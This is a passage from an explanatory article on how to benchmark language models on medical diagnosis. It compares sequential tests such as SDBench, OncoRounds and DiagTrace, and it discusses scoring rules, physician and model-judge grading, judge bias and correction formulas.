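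The tally also leaves out the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis after one visit has a low recorded cost, although the patient would still need further tests and might be harmed. Readers therefore need to consider accuracy and cost together.

### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft also built a system to take the test, called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). A single language model plays a panel of five physicians with different jobs:

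- keeping a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses
- choosing up to three tests per round that best distinguish between them
- looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis
- objecting to expensive tests that add little
- checking that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each round of discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. One version also sees the estimated price of its tests and can cancel them. Another version, the ensemble, runs several panels separately, and a further panel chooses among their answers.

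All the figures in the table are for the NEJM cases. The 2025 figures come from the preprint and are now out of date. The 2026 figures come from DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article that takes them from the public author version of the *Science* paper.

| System | Year | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 2025 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
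| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 2025 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 2025 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 2025 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 2026 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 2026 | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-4o spent about a third as much as o3 but got half its cases wrong. Nori and colleagues call this a false economy, because weaker models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one.

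The panel reduced cost much more than it improved accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would miss most of its effect. With GPT-5, it raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 cases in 304, and cut the estimated cost by 35%. The budget version cost 73% less than GPT-5 alone and was 2 points more accurate, or about six cases.

It's less clear that the panel itself caused the improvement. The models without it received a very short prompt to order tests and ask questions, with no advice on cost or on reconsidering a diagnosis. A single model with detailed instructions might have saved much of the same money. In the preprint, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Weaker models gained more, which better instructions could also explain.

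GPT-5 scored almost the same as o3, but the two versions of the benchmark may differ in their settings, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 is no better. GPT-5 is also old by now, since *KlinikeBench* includes GPT-6 Astra.

### A patient with bleeding gums

One case in the *Science* paper shows how a diagnosis can go wrong, which the accuracy figures do not. For months, the patient had been falling repeatedly, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to DoNews, GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, including those that control automatic functions such as blood pressure. It ordered one test after another and settled on a combination of causes that did not include the real one.

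MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's history of gastric bypass surgery, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and of rarely eating fruit. The panel ordered a vitamin C blood test to check for scurvy, which is caused by a lack of the vitamin, and the result confirmed the diagnosis.

A static version would describe the operation, the diet and the gums within a few paragraphs, making the pattern much easier to see. In the sequential version, the model has to keep looking for an explanation of the gums after finding a plausible one for the legs.

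The preprint gives the costs for a similar case, in which a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The model o3, working alone, proposed antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, MAI-DxO suggested that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed high acetone, and MAI-DxO gave the right diagnosis for $795.

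The researchers chose these two cases to illustrate the system's strengths, so the cases aren't evidence of how often it does this. But they show why a transcript is useful, because nobody could tell from the final answers alone whether a model had misread the evidence or never asked for it.

### Ordinary abdominal pain

SDBench's NEJM cases are difficult by design and include no healthy people. The MIMIC clinical decision-making benchmark uses cases that are much more ordinary. According to PhysioNet, which hosts it, the benchmark covers 2,400 real patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of four common conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. The designers reduced each record to the information needed to reach the physician's diagnosis,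 and a model can request it piece by piece.

The large number of patients makes small differences between models easier to detect. But because every patient has one of four conditions, the benchmark can't test whether a model would recognise a ruptured aneurysm or an ectopic pregnancy, or whether it would send home a patient with nothing serious.

Later work on the same four conditions suggests that the answer list matters. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the prompt names all four and asks the model to pick one and state whether it has enough evidence to be confident. GPT-4o's overall scores were in the mid-90s, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's were about 90. On SDBench, GPT-4o got 49% right. The cases, answer format and scoring all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the answer list alone, but the high scores show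 that a sequential test isn't necessarily hard. The confidence question is useful for testing when a model stops, provided that the benchmark also checks how often the model's confident answers are right.

The *Science* version of SDBench adds a middle option, a second set of 325 emergency patients, also from MIMIC records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 80% accurate on these more typical cases, slightly below its score on the NEJM puzzles, although physicians found the emergency cases easier. The Gatekeeper may have to invent more findings when it works from hospital records, or the diagnoses in those records may be less certain than those in a published teaching case. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

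### Why models stop asking

OncoRounds examines more closely how models search for information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and long-term treatment planning. In every round the model requests one item at a time, then gives a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

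The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The models requested less and less as the cases went on.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

By the third round, some models requested only one or two items and never received the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

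Braitsch and colleagues conclude that current models in this field are limited mainly by poor information-seeking rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation between better searching and better diagnosis fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because medical knowledge could produce both. A model that knows more about leukaemia will also know which genetic tests to request. Giving every model the full set of results would help separate the two explanations. If the weaker models then caught up, poor searching was the cause of their worse diagnoses.

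Part of the decline also comes from the answer key, which requires a more detailed diagnosis in later rounds. Correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% in the first round to 41.6% in the third, but completely wrong ones also fell, from 17.0% to 11.6%, while partly correct ones rose. In one case of relapsed leukaemia, 26 of the 29 models that were right at first lost full credit by the end. They had generally identified the right kind of leukaemia but left out details such as its genetic subtype and risk category.

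The same problem affects the evidence that models' early mistakes tend to persist. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 65.6% remained so in the third. The researchers describe this as nearly twice the rate at which correct diagnoses stayed correct, but by their own counts that rate was 49.2%. In some cases where the error persisted, the model may have improved its diagnosis while the required answer became more specific.

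The share of information obtained is also an awkward target because a model could reach 100% by ordering everything, which SDBench's cost measure would penalise heavily. For the chest pain cases, physicians could instead mark the few findings that no safe work-up should omit, such as the electrocardiogram, and the score could be how often the model obtains them.

### DiagTrace: testing the search alone

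SDBench and OncoRounds test searching and diagnosing together, so a model that asks the wrong questions can get the same score as one that misreads the answers. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two skills by giving the model the final diagnosis at the start. The model then has to find the evidence behind it.

The benchmark has 510 published case reports from eight specialties. Software divided each report into a series of findings, about 12 per case. The tested model receives the opening and the diagnosis, then has 15 turns to request information. Each turn, another model, GPT-4.1 mini, returns one matching finding or replies that nothing is available. That reply might reveal the diagnosis, but this is less of a problem here than in SDBench because the tested model already has it.

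The scoring compares the model's requests with the order of events in the report. Suppose the reference for the man with chest pain is history, examination, laboratory, imaging, with two laboratory results and one finding of each other type. A model requests one laboratory result, then the history, then the imaging. The worked example in the table leaves out the benchmark's weights, and the last column gives the lowest and highest scores of the four models tested.

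| Measure | What it counts | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category recall | Types of information in the reference that the model requested | 3/4 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Event-level recall | Individual findings that the model obtained | 3/5 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Longest-common-subsequence recall | The longest series of types in the same order as the reference, allowing gaps | 2/4 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
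| Pairwise order accuracy | Pairs of requests in the same order as the reference | 2/3 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Tversky alignment | Overlap, reduced for missed and unnecessary types | 3/(3 + β) | 0.33 to 0.40 |

The general formula for the last measure is m/(m + αu + βn), where m is the number of matched types, u the number of unnecessary ones, n the number missed, and α and β set the penalties for the last two. In the benchmark, a pathology result carries four times the weight of a history or examination finding. The designers chose these weights by judgement, and a family doctor might well choose others.

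The best model depended on the measure. Kimi K2.5 had the best Tversky alignment and category recall, while Claude Haiku 4.5 obtained slightly more individual findings. GPT-4.1 mini used the fewest turns, about 10 on average, but had the lowest event-level recall.

The measures of order are the least reliable. They depend on the article reporting events in the order they happened, and authors often use a different order. When two people checked the full sequence for two articles, both found discrepancies in the order of events in each article. Even if the timeline were accurate, a model that reached the diagnosis by a quicker route than the original physicians would lose marks.

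The most useful part of the design is a baseline that any sequential benchmark could copy. Wang and colleagues wrote a fixed checklist of requests and used it in the same order for every patient, whatever the diagnosis or earlier replies. They ran it on 16 cases and compared its event-level recall with each model's over the same number of turns.

| Model | Gain over the checklist | Clearly better? |
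|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.022 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.159 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.207 | Yes |

"Clearly better" means that the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 may well have a real advantage that a test of only 16 cases was too small to confirm. GPT-4.1 mini's gain is about a quarter of one finding per case, even though the model, unlike the checklist, had the diagnosis. These are small or older models, and stronger ones might do much better. Without the checklist for comparison, an event-level recall of 0.58 might have looked like skilful questioning.

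Knowing the diagnosis also changes the task. A physician who knows that the man is having a heart attack has good reason to request the electrocardiogram and troponin, but much less reason to compare the blood pressure in his two arms, which matters while a dissection is still possible. DiagTrace therefore tests whether a model can collect the evidence for a known disease, which is easier than choosing questions that distinguish between several possible diseases. The four models requested pathology in 74% to 86% of the cases that contained it, but physical examination findings in only 25% to 42%. They may have been looking for confirmation. The higher weight on pathology does not affect these figures, which are simple counts.

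### The price of realism

The three interactive benchmarks deal differently with the same practical problems.

| | SDBench | OncoRounds | DiagTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used | 304 NEJM cases and 325 emergency patients | 20 | 225 for the main comparison |
| What the model has at the start | A short summary | A clinical scenario, updated each round | The opening and the diagnosis |
| Reply when the item is missing | An invented result | A notice that it isn't available yet, or a pointer to a similar item | A notice that it is unavailable |
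| What limits the search | The cost tally | The run ends after too many wrong requests | 15 turns |

Every simulated part can introduce its own errors. In a static test, all models read the same text, and errors outside the model come mainly from the case, the reference diagnosis and the grading. In SDBench, they can also come from the Gatekeeper's replies, the results it invents and the price estimates. Two models that ask different questions also see different information about the same patient.

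Some failures have little to do with medicine. In OncoRounds, 17.2% of requests were invalid and another 15.2% were for items that weren't available yet. A model that phrases requests badly can look like one that doesn't know what to ask, so the hospital should read a sample of rejected requests before drawing conclusions about clinical skill.

Sequential benchmarks also tend to be small. In OncoRounds, a single patient is 5% of the total, whereas RareArena has tens of thousands of static cases. The main obstacle to building larger sequential benchmarks is the expense of preparing cases detailed enough to cover unexpected questions and having physicians check the replies. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since running MAI-DxO on a case cost about $0.15 in 2025.

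The hospital therefore needs a sequential test only if its claim covers the model's choice of which questions to ask or tests to order. The best arrangement is then to run static and sequential versions of the same cases, with the same model and answer format, and to add a third run that uses a fixed checklist of questions.

If a model diagnoses a case correctly when given all the findings but incorrectly when it has to request them, the transcript should show which finding it never requested or where it stopped too soon. If it is wrong both times, better questions probably wouldn't have helped. The hospital can also give a second model the findings that the first collected before reaching a wrong diagnosis. If the second model gets the diagnosis right, the first asked good questions but misread the answers.

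## Scoring a written diagnosis

If the hospital shows no answer options, each model returns a written diagnosis or a list of diagnoses, and the hospital needs a rule for deciding whether the answer matches the reference. Software can compare the words, physicians can read the answers, or another language model can grade them. Each method leads to different mistakes, which can change which model ranks first.

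### Comparing the words

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference. Gao and colleagues used it in DR.BENCH for labels and copied phrases, where only one string is right. Exact match fails on written diagnoses because most diseases have several names. "Myocardial infarction" is the medical term for a heart attack, but exact match marks it wrong if the reference is "heart attack".

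Word overlap gives partial credit. ROUGE-L, which Gao's team used for its lists of diagnoses, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose that series has L words, the reference has m and the answer has n. Recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the usual score gives them equal weight:

ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n)

Nori and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example from SDBench. Two physicians might call the same heart infection "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" but treat it the same way. The table uses the first name as the reference answer and adds two answers that no physician would accept.

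| Answer | L | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| No evidence of bacterial endocarditis | 2 | 2/2 | 2/5 | 0.57 |

The answer that rules out endocarditis scores highest, and the meningitis answer scores twice as much as the acceptable one, although meningitis is an infection around the brain. The meningitis answer and the acceptable answer each share one word with the reference. The formula gives "bacterial" and "endocarditis" equal weight, although only "endocarditis" names the disease. The acceptable answer scores lower because it has extra words, even though those words identify the bacterium.

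### Matching concepts

A better program compares meanings. It uses the US National Library of Medicine's Unified Medical Language System, a database that groups different names for the same concept under one identifier. The program looks up the diagnoses in the answer and the reference and checks whether their identifiers match, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same.

The two endocarditis diagnoses still don't match, because one is a type of the other. The scoring software can follow the database's links from narrower concepts to broader ones and accept a closely related diagnosis, but the designer has to decide how close it must be. "Heart disease" is a few links above endocarditis, and accepting it would give credit for a diagnosis too vague to guide treatment. The software also has to recognise negations such as "no evidence of" and work out whether "MI" means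 myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve.

Like scoring by diagnosis code, concept matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works best when the model is told to give only a short disease name. When it makes an error, an auditor can find the faulty entry and correct it for every model at once.

### Top-1, top-5 and top-10

A matching rule determines whether one named disease is correct. For a ranked list, the hospital also has to choose k, the number of suggestions counted in top-k accuracy. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported top-k accuracy for every k from 1 to 5 on 70 CPCs.

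The choice of k determines what the score measures. Top-1 accuracy estimates how often a physician who acted on the first answer alone would treat the right disease. Top-5 accuracy is closer to how a busy physician would use a model for a second opinion, by reading a short list. Top-10 accuracy mostly measures whether the model can produce the right diagnosis at all. If the man with chest pain had an aortic dissection and the model listed it seventh, the response would be scored wrong on top-1 and top-5 but correct on top-10, even though his physician might not read far enough down the list to order the scan.

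The order of the competitors can change with k. *Multimodal large language models for oral lesion diagnosis*, a review, includes a study that compared two models with human experts:

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 76% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% | 71% | 83% |
| Experts | 59% | 71% | 86% |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o by 13 points when only the first answer counted, but lost by 5 when the first three counted. When the first five counted, all three models were within 3 points of each other. A researcher who chose k, the number of answers counted, after seeing these results could declare almost any winner, so the hospital should choose it beforehand.

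A longer list of diagnoses can greatly raise top-k accuracy even if the program ignores the case. Suppose ten conditions account for 92% of patients with chest pain, and the most common accounts for 30%. A program that listed those ten for every patient, with the most common first, would have a top-10 accuracy of 92% and a top-1 accuracy of 30%.

CPCs have no such short list of common answers, but a long differential raises scores there too. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of 50 recent CPCs. A typical presentation has about 1,080 words. The right disease was among GPT-5's ten suggestions in 42% of cases, among its first three in 14%, and first in 12%. The automated grader may have been lenient in places, but the gap between the top-10 and top-1 scores is too large to dismiss.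 Much of a top-10 score may come from guesses a model can make from the patient's age and main symptom alone. The hospital can measure this by running every model on just the opening sentence and reporting that score beside the full-case score, with the same k for both.

### Grading by physicians

Physicians can recognise an unfamiliar synonym and judge whether a missing detail matters. In many studies of CPCs, they grade differentials using the Bond score, a scale of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on which 5 means that the differential contains the correct diagnosis. Physician grading is expensive, and physicians disagree with one another about the scores.

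*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* shows that graders can disagree about what counts as the same diagnosis even in a favourable setting. Two specialists marked 600 model responses as correct or incorrect and agreed on 574 of them (95.7%). Most of the 26 disagreements were about synonyms or closely related terms, and the specialists could have settled these by agreeing on written rules for equivalent terms before they began.

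Raw agreement can look impressive for a bad reason. If 90% of answers are correct, two graders who each accept nine answers in ten at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two specialists had a kappa of 0.90, which implies that chance alone would have given them about 57% agreement. Their actual agreement was nine-tenths of the way from that level to 100%.

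Graders agree less when they score the quality of an answer on a scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses for inpatients, and second panels of physicians rescored 30 of the cases. The rank correlation between the two sets of diagnosis scores was only 0.40. A jury of language models reached 0.68 with the original panels on 300 case diagnoses. Thirty cases are too few to establish that the jury is the better grader, but the low correlation between panels is a reason not to treat one panel's scores as the truth.

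### The SDBench rubric

SDBench, like most recent benchmarks with written answers, uses a model judge. The judge, OpenAI's o3, receives the full case file and a physician-written rubric. It can use the case file to check details missing from the reference answer, such as which bacterium caused an infection. It compares the two diagnoses on the core disease, cause, site in the body, specificity and completeness, then gives a score from 1 to 5.

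The last column below applies the rubric to the man with chest pain, whose reference diagnosis is an inferior ST-elevation heart attack. A physician might dispute one or two of these examples.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis or a more specific one, with no unrelated additions | Inferior ST-elevation heart attack from a blocked right coronary artery |
| 4 | The core disease is right, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong | ST-elevation heart attack |
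| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or the right disease alongside an unrelated one | Heart attack and pneumonia |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common, so the work-up would go in the wrong direction | Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap, and acting on it would probably cause harm | Acid reflux |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's management would be largely the same. The man would still go for catheter treatment if the answer left out "inferior". This rule is sensible for a benchmark about care, although a research registry that records which artery was blocked might count only a 5 as correct. Publishing the number of answers at each score lets readers apply their own cut-off and makes the benchmark easier to compare with stricter ones like DiagnosisArena, which counts only exact matches as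 correct.

The rubric also penalizes unnecessary diagnoses. If a model correctly names a heart attack but adds pneumonia, its score drops to 3 and it fails the case, whereas a top-2 score would give it full credit.

### What the validation can support

To test the judge, physicians at Microsoft independently graded two diagnoses for each of the 56 cases in the test set, one from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one from a human physician. Nori's team reduced all the scores to correct or incorrect and calculated kappa between the judge and the Microsoft physicians, which was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. The judge and the Microsoft physicians disagreed on five diagnoses, and in four of them the physicians thought the judge had been too strict.

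Kappa depends on the share of answers accepted as correct as well as on the rate of agreement, so the lower kappa doesn't show that the judge was worse at grading the system. Suppose that a judge agrees with physicians on 53 of 56 answers in each of two sets. If both accept about 90% of the answers in the first set, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.70. If both accept about 30% in the second, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.87. MAI-DxO was right far more often than the physicians, so most of the difference in kappa in SDBench could have arisen this way.

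A check this small is good evidence about the judge's accuracy on those two sets of answers, but weaker evidence about its accuracy on the other models tested. MAI-DxO got most of its cases right, so the judge had few wrong answers to reject. If there were eight and it rejected them all, its true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as 31%. A rate that high would inflate the score of a model that fails half its cases much more than that of a system that is seldom wrong. Other models also phrase their answers differently, and some hedge more, which may affect how accurately the judge scores them.

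The judge and the best system both ran on o3, which could have inflated that system's scores. The physicians complained that the judge was too strict, which is evidence against this, but five disagreements are too few to rule it out.

Other validations are narrower still. In *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*, a test of traditional Chinese medicine, three physicians scored 50 answers, all from Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores correlated at 0.81 with the judge's. Correlation measures whether two graders put answers in a similar order, so a judge that scored every answer 0.2 lower than the physicians did would correlate perfectly with them and still make every model look worse than it is.

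A larger check can also reveal errors in the reference diagnoses. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, the automated grader matched the physicians' consensus on 167 of 181 diagnoses (92.3%) from one system. In 4.4% of the cases, the physicians found the system's diagnosis clinically valid even though it disagreed with the hospital record.

### Choosing a judge

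Reviews differ widely on how good model judges are, partly because the tasks differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as checking extracted facts, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety, where physicians agreed with each other hardly any better.

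The definition of agreement matters just as much. In one study in the first review, a judge's agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when the standard changed from matching at least one expert to matching the majority. When experts disagree, matching any one of them is much easier than matching the majority.

Buckley and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of judges, using 9,217 scores that physicians had given in seven earlier studies. For the same differentials on CPCs, physicians awarded 88% of the marks on average, GPT-5 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude as the judge could therefore lower every model's result on a benchmark by 9 points. On emergency cases, however, Claude gave 82% where physicians gave 78%, so adding a constant to its scores would not correct them.

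Averaging the three judges' scores didn't help with the CPCs. The ensemble came within one point of the physicians' Bond score for 83% of answers, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone and 92% for two physicians. All three judges were too strict on these cases, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

Buckley's team got better results by training Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, on physician-graded answers from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the CPCs rose from 82% to 92%. Putting five graded examples in the prompt gave inconsistent results. The trained judge, called PrecepTron, can run on a hospital's own computers, which matters if the cases contain patient data. But it learns the preferences of the physicians who graded its examples, including their leniency, so another panel might disagree with it.

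Agreement within one point can also hide the errors that matter most to a benchmark. SDBench counts a diagnosis as correct if it scores 4 or higher, so a judge that gives 3 where a physician gives 4 marks a correct diagnosis as wrong. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines a possible cause, the tendency of model raters to avoid the ends of clinical scales. This bias would change an SDBench result if it lowered a 4 to a 3, but not if it lowered a 5 to a 4. Validation should therefore compare judges with physicians on the same correct-or-incorrect decision that the published score uses.

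### Judges that prefer their own answers

Many benchmarks use a judge that is also one of the models under test, or is closely related to one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this overlap in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each answer.

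A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the seven other judges gave it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric hardly changed the average (1.26). Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions, so hiding the models' names does not prevent the bias. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers, perhaps their style or the kind of evidence they use.

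Scores alone could have concealed GPT-5.6 Terra's bias toward its own answers. It scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

By contrast, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when they tested three judges on four tasks. Two of the three judges were older than the models Ansari's team used from the same companies, but the type of task probably matters too. Deciding whether a differential contains a known disease depends less on the judge's taste than ranking eight long answers without a reference. Ansari's team hasn't finished its comparison with physicians, so we don't yet know whether a model's own verdict or the other judges' verdict is closer to a clinician's. The chest pain test can still use model judges, but it should measure their self-preference.

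### Longer answers

In the same experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. In simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with an improvement of up to 3 places. Some of this advantage may be justified, because longer answers can be more complete.

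*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study outside medicine, comes closer to isolating the effect of length by padding answers with extra text. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer versions (+0.44 and +0.40, where 0 means no preference), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). Changing the judge can change whether a model gains or loses from writing long answers.

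A diagnosis benchmark can avoid most of these problems by giving the judge less to read. The hospital can ask each model to write a disease name of at most 15 words on a separate line, and send only that line to the judge. For ranked lists, it can ask the judge only for the position of the reference diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for this and similar narrow tasks. A clinician's check of the results found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96.

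*ROUNDS* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-5-mini, the written diagnosis and the question's original answer options, and has it pick the option that the diagnosis describes. The judge isn't told which option is correct, so the reference answer can't bias its choice. This method may still give vague answers too much credit. If a model writes "lymphoma" and only one option is a lymphoma, the judge will probably choose it, even though the model never identified the type.

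### Correcting the score for judge error

Once physicians have checked a judge, the hospital can estimate what the score would have been without its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. The observed score includes correct answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that slipped through:

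observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 80% of a model's answers. The estimated share of answers that are actually correct is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70/0.85, or about 82%. This is slightly higher than 80% because, in 1,000 answers, the judge would reject about 41 correct ones and accept only about 18 wrong ones.

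The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.90 came from 18 correct rejections among 20 wrong answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97, and the corrected score anywhere from 77% to 84%. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the judge gets closer to guessing and the formula becomes useless.

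A judge's errors are most harmful when they differ between the systems it compares. In this invented example, the judge sometimes marks model A's correct answers wrong because they are terse, and too readily accepts model B's wrong answers because they are fluent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 82% | 78% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
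| Observed accuracy | 75% | 81% |
| Judge's agreement with physicians | 91% | 94% |

The better model scores 6 points lower, even though the judge agrees with physicians on more than 90% of answers from each model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this can happen when judges favour their own outputs. Using one average correction for both models would still leave B ahead, because both scores would be adjusted by the same formula. Using each model's own rates recovers the 82% and 78%.

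### A grading protocol

For the chest pain cases, the hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Write the equivalence rule before any model has answered. It should list accepted synonyms and say what happens to answers that are broader than the reference, more specific, or contain a second disease. For example, the hospital might accept "STEMI", the usual abbreviation for an ST-elevation heart attack, but reject "acute coronary syndrome", which also covers conditions that don't need a catheter at once. Two physicians can try the rule on some practice answers, settle their disputes and then leave it alone. If the rubric has several criteria, the hospital has to check the judge on each one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

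2. Blind the graders. Put every answer in the same layout, remove the models' names, shuffle the order and mix in some diagnoses by physicians. The people checking the judge shouldn't see its decisions either. Because a model judge can favour its own answers even when it doesn't know whose they are, choose one from a company whose models aren't in the test, or run a second judge and see whether the ranking changes.

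3. Have two physicians independently grade a sample of answers from every model, including answers that the judge accepted and answers that it rejected. Report their kappa and raw agreement before they discuss anything, and let a third physician settle the rest. The *ROUNDS* researchers used this design, with two resident physicians who saw neither the model's name nor the judge's decision. They reviewed only five accepted and five rejected answers per model, however. If a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, a single mistake among those five accepted answers would change the model's estimated accuracy by 16 points.

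4. Report the judge's errors separately for each model, next to the corrected score. A sample chosen by the judge's decisions doesn't give sensitivity and specificity directly, but there is a simpler calculation. If the judge accepted 80% of a model's answers, and the physicians agree with 98% of the acceptances but would have accepted 20% of the rejections, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.20, or about 82%. With 100 answers of each kind, the checking adds an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. If two models are closer than that, physicians should grade all the answers on which the models' results differ.

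## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

If a hospital sends a judge only the disease name, the judge can't grade the explanation the model wrote to support it. Grading that explanation as well can help, because a diagnosis can be correct despite poor reasoning or wrong despite sound reasoning.

Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack in the man with chest pain and explains only that heart attacks are common in smokers of his age. The diagnosis is right, but the explanation leaves out the electrocardiogram and the troponin result. It would apply equally to a smoker of the same age with an aortic dissection.

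Suppose a second man has the same history and test results, and equal blood pressures in both arms, but a dissection has blocked his coronary artery. A model considers every finding and concludes that an ordinary heart attack is much more likely, but that a dissection is still possible. Its reasoning is about as good as the evidence allows, even though its answer is wrong.

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar error by DeepSeek-R1 on a question about treatment. The model recognised that a patient's limb had lost its blood supply, identified an irregular heartbeat as the likely source of the clot, and stressed that the limb needed urgent treatment. It then chose surgery, but the correct next step was heparin, a blood thinner. Scored only on accuracy, this response would get zero, the same as a response that missed the blocked artery altogether.

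### Grading a write-up with R-IDEA

Medical educators grade written reasoning with the Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, which awards up to 10 points for how well a clinician documents the reasoning in a case. A model might write this about the first man:

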